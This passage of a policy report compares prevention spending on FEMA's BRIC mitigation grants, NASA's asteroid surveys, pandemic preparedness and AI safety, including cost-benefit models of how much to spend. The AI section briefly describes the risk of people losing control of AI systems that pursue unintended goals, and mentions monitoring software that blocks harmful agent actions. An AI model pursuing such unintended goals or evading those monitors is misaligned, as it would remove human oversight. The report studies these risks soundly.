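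Applicants must also pay part of the cost, generally a quarter. Wisconsin gives school districts almost no state aid for buildings, so a district often has to ask local voters for higher taxes. The price can rise while the district waits, as it did for storm shelters in the region after neighbouring Minnesota began requiring them in new schools.

### Why FEMA cancelled the programme

On 2 April 2025, FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, ordered the agency to cancel the 2024 round of BRIC grants and stop awarding money to projects it had already selected. Projects under way needed his approval for any extension. Two days later, the agency announced that it was ending the programme. A spokesperson called BRIC "wasteful and ineffective" and more concerned with political agendas than with helping disaster victims. CBS News reports that by March 2026 the agency was criticising BRIC for having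 become too bureaucratic under President Biden and for having focused on climate change.

GAO's figures partly support the complaint about bureaucracy, since closing 37 subgrants in about five years is slow. The figures are weak evidence of waste, however, because FEMA had not yet spent most of the money. Cancelling the grants also wasted planning that towns had already paid for. Chris Currie, who directs GAO's homeland security work, says in CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* that officials called the programme wasteful without thinking the decision through.

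FEMA planned to use most of the money for response. On 16 April, FEMA (2025) estimated that more than $3.6 billion would stay in the Disaster Relief Fund for response and recovery. That is about the difference between what it had selected for projects and what it had obligated. The fund's report for June recorded the removal of $4.071 billion from the amount set aside for BRIC, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

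Under the advisory, towns could finish fully funded projects if construction had started, but FEMA would end those where it had not. A project in its design phase might stop once the design was complete, before anything was built.

Besides the cancellation, two other decisions caused delays. In February 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, stopped all payments of obligated grant money. From June, Secretary Kristi Noem's office also reviewed every grant above $100,000. NPR's *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (2026) describes a wildfire programme in Placerville, California, where county staff spent three years preparing to protect more than 500 homes and then waited over a year for FEMA to approve the plan. Noem's successor ended the reviews in April 2026, when FEMA still owed communities almost $10 billion, mostly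 for repairs after disasters.

### The states' case and the rulings

Twenty-two states, or their governors, and the District of Columbia took part in the lawsuit. They accepted that FEMA could reject any particular application, but argued that it had no power to close the whole programme. Their case relied on several limits that Congress had set:

- A law bars FEMA from substantially reducing its functions without Congress's permission, and mitigation is one of those functions.
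- The 2024 appropriations act prohibits moving money within an account to increase or decrease funding for grant programmes. FEMA had tried to move BRIC's money to relief after disasters.
- Disaster law guarantees each state a minimum amount of mitigation funding each year, and the infrastructure law requires FEMA to offer another $200 million a year from 2022 to 2026.

The government replied that it had not ended the programme and was still paying what it owed under existing agreements. It also argued that the states had lost nothing, because they had no right to money that FEMA had not yet awarded. Stearns rejected this defence. Over about seven months, FEMA had asked for more information on only six of nearly 700 selected projects, and none of those requests had led to an award. He agreed with the states on all three limits and ruled on 11 December 2025 that the cancellation was unlawful.

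His *Summary Judgment Order* (2025) required FEMA to reverse the cancellation "promptly" and banned it from spending the money on anything except pre-disaster mitigation. It set no date for a new round of grants. The order also left FEMA free to choose among qualified applicants and to ask Congress to end the programme.

In February, the states asked Stearns to enforce the ruling. He found that FEMA had kept the money in the mitigation account and told the relevant officials about his ruling, but had not reopened the 2024 round. In his *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order* (2026), dated 6 March, he gave the agency 14 days to tell each state the status of its projects and 21 days to invite new applications. He accepted that layoffs and a freeze in the department's budget had caused some of the delay.

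FEMA sent the status notices on 18 March and opened the new round on 25 March, two days before the deadline (FEMA, 2026). The round opened 15 weeks after the December ruling, but Bureaucracy Times is wrong to call it three weeks late. FEMA gave applicants until 23 July and limited each one to 15% of the $1 billion available (FEMA, 2026). The new rules also ended funding for hazard mitigation planning.

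### What a delay costs

Delays can affect towns and counties that have already won a grant. One example is a flood-control project in San Bernardino County, California, which CBS News prices at $15 million and lists among the state's pending projects, some of which date from 2022. The county says its application allowed for five years of cost increases. It expects to stay within that allowance and says it is continuing with the design.

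Suppose the $15 million is enough to build in 2027 and costs rise by 5% a year. If FEMA pays 75%, its grant is $11.25 million and the county pays the remaining $3.75 million. Two more years of waiting would raise the cost to about $16.5 million. If the grant stays the same, the county has to cover the whole increase, so its payment rises by 41%, to about $5.3 million.

Currie says many projects could not continue because their costs had doubled. At $30 million, the county would owe $18.75 million, five times its original share. Doubling the cost would also halve the project's benefit-cost ratio if its benefits stayed the same. A project that would have returned $2 for each dollar spent would only break even, and the county might be right to abandon it.

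If other prices and the county's revenue rose as fast as construction costs, the project would be no more expensive in real terms, but a fixed grant would cover less of it. The county would also face the flood risk for longer. If the finished project would prevent an average of $1 million of damage a year, a two-year delay would add $2 million in expected damage. Part of that loss is recoverable, because a project that is finished later can also stay in service until later.

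The risk created by a delay is easy to overlook if no disaster happens in the meantime. No significant tornado has hit Cuba City in recent years, so no one has yet died for lack of the shelter, but the children have had less protection throughout the delay. Communities whose projects protect essential services face a similar risk. WHQR's *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate resiliency* (2026) reports that Hickory, North Carolina, was waiting for millions of dollars to protect a wastewater plant from floods, and that Hillsborough's plan to move a pump station off the floodplain had stalled.

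### What the legal mandate secured

The lawsuit kept several billion dollars available for prevention. Under the preliminary order of August 2025, FEMA returned the $4 billion it had tried to move. Projects FEMA had already selected needed about $3.6 billion more, so BRIC's balance of about $5.1 billion could cover them and most or all of the new round. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the fund's monthly reports showed no money added to BRIC since March 2025, even though disasters had continued.

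Recovering the money did not lead quickly to approved projects. Emergency management officials told CBS News that by November 2026 FEMA had approved none of California's pending BRIC projects that year and was paying slowly for those already under way. Some California communities had given up on their projects. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities elsewhere scaling theirs back. FEMA still invited another round of applications in the autumn, which could lengthen the queue unless the agency also reviews applications faster.

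Representative Pete Aguilar, a California Democrat, accuses the president of releasing disaster money to Republican areas while making California wait. The original cancellation doesn't fit that pattern, because two-thirds of the counties that lost BRIC money had voted for Trump, but that is weak evidence of how FEMA has handled projects since the court order. Cuts to the FEMA staff who handle California's projects could also explain the delays there.

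The court could not remove these delays because the laws it enforced protect the programme and its money but not particular projects. The guaranteed minimum for each state is only $575,000 a year. That totals less than $29 million for all 50 states, which would not pay for two projects like San Bernardino's. The March order required FEMA to say when it expected to deal with extensions and move projects from design to construction, but it did not set a date for approving them.

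GAO made seven recommendations, including faster reviews and performance goals, and FEMA accepted them in September 2026. Congress could go further and require the agency to decide on each application within a fixed time. A deadline would help towns plan and make delays easier to challenge in court. But without enough reviewers, FEMA might meet it by rejecting difficult projects or approving weak ones. Towns would also still have to find contractors and their share of the cost.

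## Asteroid surveys and pandemic preparedness

Congress has twice set NASA a deadline for finding asteroids that could hit the Earth. NASA came close to meeting the first, but had done less than half the work when the second passed. Governments have set deadlines for pandemic preparedness too, but meeting them depends on nearly 200 countries, and it is much harder to check whether they have been met.

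### Two asteroid mandates

Finding an asteroid gives governments time to deflect it or evacuate the area it would hit. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that there is still no way to deflect an asteroid threatening a city.

Surveys also show which asteroids are harmless. In January 2025, the estimated chance that the newly discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the level at which NASA has to notify the rest of the government. By February, further observations had reduced the estimate to almost nothing, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

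Both mandates concern near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets that come within 30 million miles of the Earth's orbit. In 1998, Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 1 kilometre across within ten years. One kilometre is roughly the size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Astronomy (2025) reports that astronomers knew of about 200 such asteroids at the time, some 20% of the total.

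SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids* credits NASA with meeting this goal. NASA was a little late, announcing only in 2011 that astronomers had found more than 90% of the asteroids. An undated NASA tally lists 874 found and estimates that about 50 remain, which means the search is about 95% complete.

The second mandate, the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, set NASA the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region but probably not the whole world, so the first survey dealt with most of the risk of a global catastrophe.

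| Date | Found, 1 km or more | Found, 140 m or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | about 20% | – |
| 2011 | 93% | – |
| September 2014 | 95% | 24% |
| September 2019 | – | about 35% |
| 2022 | – | about 40% |
| April 2025 | – | about 45% |

*Share of the estimated number of near-Earth objects that astronomers had found.*

Sources disagree about the share of 140-metre objects found by September 2014. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) cites an earlier audit that put it at 10%. The inspector general now gives 24%, which fits the other evidence better. According to *NASA Wants a New Space Telescope to Hunt Asteroids*, astronomers had found 8,788 of these objects by September 2019 and were adding about 500 a year. At that rate, they would have known of about 6,300 five years earlier, or a quarter of the estimated 25,000.

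In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer put the share of asteroids found at about 40%. This is probably a rounded figure rather than a decline, because NASA's tally of 11,373 found and about 14,000 remaining gives 45%. At the 2020 deadline the share was a little over 35%, or about 40% of the 90% target. This delivery rate has since risen to about 50%.

### Why the second goal was harder

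To meet the first goal, astronomers had to find about 630 more objects in ten years, or 63 a year. They could do much of this with modest telescopes, including some that the US Air Force had built to track satellites. The second goal required them to catalogue almost 23,000 objects in 15 years, or about 1,500 a year. Even at 500 a year, they would have found only a third of the objects by the deadline.

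Smaller asteroids are also much harder to see. The sunlight an asteroid reflects depends on its area, so a 140-metre asteroid reflects about a fiftieth as much as a kilometre-wide one with the same surface. It has to come roughly seven times closer to the Earth to look equally bright, ignoring changes in how much sunlight reaches it. Many asteroids are dark, and others approach from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can hardly search.

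A space telescope that detects heat can find many of these objects. Amy Mainzer, who leads NASA's project to build one, told a House hearing that NASA missed the 2020 goal because its telescopes were not sensitive enough, according to Space Foundation's *U.S. House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee*. Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, gives the same reason in ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026).

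NASA lacked those telescopes largely because nobody had paid for them. Universe Today's *NASA Doesn't Receive Enough Money for Mandated Asteroid Search* reports that neither Congress nor the administration sought new money for the 2005 mandate. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that Congress assigned NASA the search but "failed to provide specific funding" for it.

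NASA's budget for finding and tracking near-Earth objects rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. It was $41 million in 2025, but inflation had reduced its buying power by roughly a quarter since 2014. The telescopes had aged to an average of more than 21 years, and two observatories told the inspector general that they had put off maintenance. Astronomers found nearly 500 objects of 140 metres or more in 2014 and about 400 in 2024.

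The inspector general also blames the way NASA chooses its missions. NASA's science directorate mostly funds exploration, and scientists who judge proposals by what they would reveal about the solar system have tended to rank asteroid surveys low. An earlier version of the space telescope, NEOCam, was a finalist in a 2015 NASA mission competition but lost. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, so a lack of public support is a poor explanation.

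Even immediate funding might not have been enough to meet the deadline. The telescope NASA is now building needs 10 to 12 years of observations to reach 90%, so a similar one would have had to launch by 2010 at the latest. NASA will have taken at least 11 years to get from its 2016 concept study to a launch. If it had started in 2005 and worked at that speed, it would have finished the survey between 2026 and 2028, several years late but about a decade earlier than it now expects. This assumes that suitable detectors could have been ready that early.

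### NEO Surveyor

In 2021, NASA estimated that the new telescope, NEO Surveyor, would cost up to $991 million over its life and launch in 2026. By November 2022, the estimate had risen to $1.6 billion and the launch had been delayed to no later than June 2028.

The inspector general attributes this mainly to unstable funding. *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* (Dreier, 2020) reports that in December 2020 NASA postponed a decision on whether to continue development, for budget reasons that it did not explain. The project received less than it requested for 2021, and for 2023 it received $90 million of the $174 million NASA had projected it would need. Bloomberg Government's *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids* quotes Joseph Masiero, a scientist on the project, who had hoped that a legal requirement "would be enough" to protect it.

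Because of the shortfall, the team postponed work on the spacecraft and renegotiated two contracts, which added $136 million to the cost. That is more than the $84 million NASA held back in 2023, and NASA still has to pay for the postponed work. But funding may not explain the whole increase of about $600 million, because the 2021 estimate was preliminary and early estimates for space missions are often too low.

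The project has since stayed within its revised budget and schedule. In July 2026, GAO reported that the project had little money in reserve and had shifted $35 million from its 2026 budget to cover 2025. Engineers had also found faults in the detector system and problems with the chamber for testing the telescope at low temperatures. Calculating an accurate orbit may require three observations of each object instead of two, which could slow the survey.

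JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives September 2027 as the telescope's earliest launch date. If it launches in late 2027 and works as planned, astronomers should reach the 90% target between 2037 and 2039, 17 to 19 years late. Without it, they would need almost 30 years at the 2024 rate of discovery. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should also find many asteroids, so the search will probably speed up even if the launch is delayed.

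NASA's planetary defence budget is due to fall after 2027, partly because the agency will have finished building the telescope. But NASA has also planned no money for a later mission, such as one to inspect a threatening asteroid at short notice. In May 2025, one full-time civil servant and one contractor were running the planetary defence office.

### Emergency money for pandemics

Pandemic preparedness includes disease surveillance, laboratories, stockpiles and vaccine research. Most of it is response capacity, although surveillance that catches an outbreak early can prevent a pandemic.

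Funding tends to rise after an outbreak and then fall. In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money. About $900 million of this was to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks, mostly over five years. In February 2018, the Washington Post reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to reduce this work in 39 of 49 countries because the money was running out. Congress later provided additional money, which let the CDC keep more of the work than it had expected.

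| Fiscal year | Global health security in the foreign aid budget |
|---|---|
| 2014, before the Ebola money | $73 million |
| 2020, agreed before Covid-19 spread | $100 million |
| 2021 | $190 million |
| 2022 | $700 million |
| 2023 | $900 million |
| 2024 | $700 million |
| 2026, as the administration proposed | $200 million |

*Regular US appropriations, excluding emergency money and the CDC's own programmes.*

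Ebola barely changed the regular foreign aid budget for pandemic preparedness, because most of the extra money was temporary. Covid-19 raised it far more. By 2023 the budget was nine times its 2020 level, and in 2024 it was still seven times that level. The cut proposed for 2026 would leave it 78% below its peak but still above its pre-pandemic level.

An appropriation also matters less if the organisation that spends it is closed. In 2025, the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had managed most of this money. The administration argued that much foreign aid did not serve American interests.

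The administration also cut domestic preparedness. In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled about $11.4 billion in Covid-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments. It said it would no longer waste money on a pandemic that was over. That is a fair reason to stop paying for mass testing, but health departments were also using the grants for laboratories and for tracking other diseases. A federal judge blocked the cuts in the states that sued.

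President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, citing its handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and what he considered an unfair American share of the cost. The WHO then reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Britain also announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Governments can therefore lose interest in preparedness for reasons unrelated to pandemics.

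### What the Pandemic Fund has raised

The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide. Countries would need $26.4 billion of this, and the rest would fund international work such as global surveillance. Much of the money was already available or expected, but they calculated that poorer countries and international bodies would need at least $10.5 billion a year in additional foreign funding.

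The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, began in 2022 to help fill this gap. Its founding donors pledged about $2 billion. In 2024 it asked for another $2 billion, and by the end of October it had pledges for nearly half of that. If donors pay all they have pledged, the total of about $3 billion, spread over four years, would provide $750 million a year, or about 7% of the extra foreign funding needed.

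In the Pandemic Fund's first round, countries asked for more than $2.5 billion and the fund awarded $338 million. By the end of 2024, it had awarded $885 million in total. The fund was never meant to cover the whole gap in preparedness funding. Its grants alone understate the new spending because recipients have to find other money for their projects, but they may also overstate it if governments relabel money they would have spent on health anyway.

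The estimate of need is also uncertain. Researchers at the University of Leeds argued in 2024 that the WHO and the World Bank had relied on thin data and paid too little attention to what the same money could do against diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. This is a serious objection to treating $10.5 billion as a precise target, but a weaker one to spending more than the fund has raised. Even if the true need were a fifth of the estimate, the fund would cover only about a third of it.

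### Two preparedness targets

Pandemic preparedness has had at least one target with a legal deadline. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 countries, required each country to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks by June 2012, though the WHO could grant extensions. By November 2014, 64 countries, about a third of the total, had told the WHO that they had these core capacities. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status.

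That is about the same delivery rate as the second asteroid survey's at its deadline, but the preparedness figures are much less reliable. Countries assessed themselves, and a health ministry may have reasons to exaggerate its abilities to foreign investors or its own voters. A country's ability to handle a major outbreak is also harder to check than an asteroid's orbit.

In 2021, the G7 group of wealthy democracies backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Britain had authorised the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Barnsley and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimated that a vaccine within 100 days could have prevented about 8.3 million deaths.

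The target remains untested because no new pandemic has started since. In early 2025, researchers in Uganda started a vaccine trial four days after the government declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus. But scientists had already developed that vaccine and had doses available, which they would not have for an unknown virus.

The US government has since cut research that could help meet the 100-day target. In August 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced the end of 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can design mRNA vaccines within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence. Kennedy said that these vaccines did not protect well against upper-airway infections and that the money should go to other kinds of vaccine. Even if he was right about infection, Covid-19 vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death,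 and vaccines that take longer to develop would make the target harder to reach.

### Why preparedness scores predicted Covid-19 poorly

In October 2019, two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both later had very high death tolls from Covid-19.

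Several early studies found that countries with higher scores on the index did not have better results, and some found that they had worse ones. The index's developers and other researchers replied that official death counts were misleading. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported 5.4 million. Countries with weak health systems tend to score badly on the index and also to miss more deaths, so low scores look harmless in the official counts.

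Age distorts the comparison in the same direction. Suppose two countries each lose 2,000 people per million to Covid-19. The older, richer country records 1,800 of them and the younger, poorer one records 200, so official figures make the richer country look nine times worse. If the richer country's population is also old enough that the same spread of infection would kill three times as many people per million there, then it has done three times better than the poorer country after adjusting for age.

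Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, corrected for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores did have lower mortality, although the United States remained an exception. Some of the researchers worked for organisations behind the index. High-scoring countries are also richer, so preparedness may not have caused the difference.

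The reply does not answer every criticism. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) estimated actual infections instead of relying on official counts, and adjusted death rates for age. It still found no clear link between preparedness scores and results, which were more closely linked to trust. The study estimated that infections would have been 40% lower if everyone had trusted other people as much as Danes do, assuming that the trust itself made the difference.

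A possible explanation is that the index mostly measures what a country has, such as laboratories and plans, rather than whether leaders will use them or people will follow advice. The American result is the clearest example. The studies give good reason to doubt that a higher score by itself means fewer deaths, but little reason to abandon laboratories and surveillance.

### A countable target and a diffuse one

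The asteroid survey has several advantages over pandemic preparedness. One agency is responsible, astronomers can estimate how many objects remain, and anyone can check the catalogue. Progress also lasts, because astronomers rarely lose an asteroid they have found and tracked. Preparedness declines when trained staff leave and stockpiled drugs expire, so a country that reaches its target can fall below it a few years later without anyone noticing.

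These advantages did not secure the money. NASA was responsible for the 2005 target, but it could not make Congress pay for a telescope or make its own science directorate prioritise one. The clear target did make the failure hard to hide, because the inspector general could report exactly how far behind the survey was. In 2022 Congress told NASA to prioritise NEO Surveyor and report every year until it reaches the 90% goal. In the audit, the inspector general cites that goal as a model and criticises vaguer goals in NASA's strategy, such as increasing its contributions to international cooperation.

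No single agency could be responsible for pandemics in the same way, because an outbreak can begin in any country and a health ministry's success depends on the public and on neighbouring countries. Governments can still measure parts of the work. Under one proposal, known as 7-1-7, health officials should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one day and complete the first steps of the response within another seven. Bochner and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Global Health*, applied it to 41 outbreaks and other health threats in five countries. Officials met all three limits in 11 of them, or 27%. This measures what people did in a real outbreak, which a preparedness score does not. But it leaves out any outbreak that officials never found, and it includes no estimate of how many they missed, such as astronomers have for asteroids.

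## How much is spent on preventing AI catastrophes

Spending on AI safety is harder to measure than spending on asteroid surveys, because private companies do much of the work and mix it with product development. The two main risks are that someone uses an AI system to do enormous harm, for example by designing a deadly virus, and that people lose control of a system that pursues goals its developers never intended.

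Prevention includes alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and evaluations, which test the systems for dangerous abilities. It also includes security against theft and other safeguards before release. Response capacity includes incident reporting and emergency plans. Resilience means defences in the rest of society, such as power grids and hospitals that can withstand an attack.

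*Building global resilience to AI risks*, by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, applies the three layers of Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues to AI: keeping a dangerous system out of use, stopping it from gaining widespread power, and stopping it from destroying humanity's long-term prospects. The layers overlap in practice. Founders Pledge lists emergency shutdown under resilience, though a company might use it minutes after noticing a problem. Software that watches AI agents and blocks harmful actions is also hard to assign to a single layer.

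### What donors, companies and governments spend

The most detailed public figures cover philanthropy. The grants listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide to grantmakers, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million of the 2025 total.

The 2026 figure is much less certain. It includes an estimated $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which assumes that its giving in the second half of the year will match the first. Another $250 million is a guess at what the OpenAI Foundation will give, based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The bulletin counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, but leaves out any grants that Coefficient has not made public.

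Anthropic has published an unusually direct measure of how much a company devotes to AI safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety. For research and development driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

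Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that is about $360 million, or $710 million a year. This figure is rough because it applies one week's share to a different six-month period, and to a total that includes ordinary office use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It also leaves out salaries.

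OpenAI's best-known figure is the roughly 20% of extra compute used by a new system for monitoring its models, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is a share of the compute used to run the monitored models, not of OpenAI's whole budget. If those models used a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would add only 2% to the total.

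There is no reliable total for government spending. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union and others began to pay for research. Philanthropy has grown so fast since then that governments may no longer be ahead. The same analysis counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, whose investors expect a profit.

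| Source of money | Period | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 2025 | about $550 million | Omits unpublished grants and counts some money twice |
| Philanthropy | 2026, expected | about $1.8 billion | Extrapolates from part of the year |
| Anthropic, compute only | 2026, annual rate | about $710 million | Relies on a one-week sample |
| OpenAI, monitoring only | August 2026 | 20% on top of monitored use | No dollar figure |
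| Other company spending | – | No reliable figure | No common definition |
| Governments | – | No reliable figure | No consistent count across countries |

*Estimates of AI safety spending. The Anthropic figure combines its safety share with an estimate of its research compute.*

The philanthropic and Anthropic figures for 2026 add up to about $2.5 billion, less than 0.01% of US GDP. The true total must be higher, but even ten times as much would be under 0.1% of GDP.

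### Why companies cannot easily separate safety from product work

Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Better security protects the public from thieves who might misuse a model, and the company from losing its most valuable property. An accountant could reasonably assign either cost to safety or to product development, or split it between the two.

Companies also move the same resources between uses. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and customers. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic gave no figure for safety research spending in its draft prospectus, and warned there that safety competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

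Any official definition would create an incentive to relabel work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for rules that would limit the compute companies use to make AI more capable. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification, so they would count doubtful work as capabilities research. That makes sense for a limit that companies might try to evade. But the same rule would understate safety spending, while a company that wants to look responsible has reason to overstate it.

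Some of the largest safety costs may never appear in a budget. When a company delays training over security concerns, its main loss is the revenue and progress it gives up. OpenAI paused part of its training for at least two weeks in summer 2026 after a security incident involving its models. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026).

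### Jones's estimate of the right amount

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much society should pay to make advanced AI less likely to cause extinction, based on the benefits of reducing that risk. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, and his main estimate counts only people alive today.

US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). In the model, society can spend money on safety for a fixed period, after which it faces the risk once. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies:

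*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of 1% for *δ*, 0.01 for *η* and 180 for *v*. Their product is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

His full estimate allows for diminishing returns and for risk that no amount of money can remove:

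*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*kx*)

In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% with no spending, money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
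|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Five years until the risk arrives | 16.9% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

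*Results from Jones's model, changing one assumption at a time.*

The model's result is least robust when spending works poorly. The model's best level of spending is 7.2% of GDP if spending a full year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, but zero if it would eliminate less than about 15%. The best share also falls when spending is very effective, because society can then eliminate most of the removable risk cheaply.

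Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not the odds that spending is worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not give an exact figure.

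As with levees, the value of spending on AI safety depends on how much of the money turns into effective work. If only 40% did in Jones's baseline, the best share of GDP to spend would fall from 15.8% to about 11%, and if less than about 24% did, it would fall to zero. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion, more than 100 times the identifiable spending for 2026. Laboratories probably could not quickly turn that much money into useful safety research.

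The model gives little support for the current level of spending. A few billion dollars a year would be right only if safety spending were barely worthwhile, or if roughly $2 billion could remove most of the risk that can be removed. The case for a substantial increase is therefore much stronger than the case for spending any particular share of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They estimate that, even using very low expert figures for the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove it. They call current underinvestment "colossal". But their figure assumes the spending would certainly eliminate the risk, and no available option guarantees that. It sets a limit on what society should pay but doesn't show what another dollar of research would achieve.

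### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Many arguments for preventing extinction rely instead on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live far in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent longtermist argument would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on people today for small reductions in risk, and they think a democratic government neither can nor needs to base policy on it.

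At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that all 340 million Americans die is worth $3.4 billion, without counting foreigners or future generations. The $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 would therefore pass a cost-benefit test if it reduced that chance by about one in two million.

Only a small reduction in risk is needed to justify the spending, but nobody can observe whether a programme has achieved it. An official could therefore justify almost any safety project by assuming a tiny reduction. Cost-benefit analysis gives a strong reason to fund work that could plausibly reduce the danger, but it helps much less in choosing between such projects.

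Shulman and Thornley would also let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. Some philosophers think governments should do more than this, because many moral traditions regard the end of humanity as far worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Both sides consider today's spending too low, so the disagreement matters less now than it would if governments had already funded everything that passed the ordinary test.

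### Whether to spend now or later

Because compute is growing quickly, a company that delays safety research can later run larger experiments on more advanced models, but the danger may also grow while it waits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice over 18 months in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute allocated to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

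In Gan's model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger in every later month. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early on, because AI systems are weaker then. Gan therefore concludes that safety compute should start high relative to customer compute and then fall. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this schedule reduces it to 51%; if the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers give up services worth about two months of normal use. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results are better evidence about timing than about the size of the danger.

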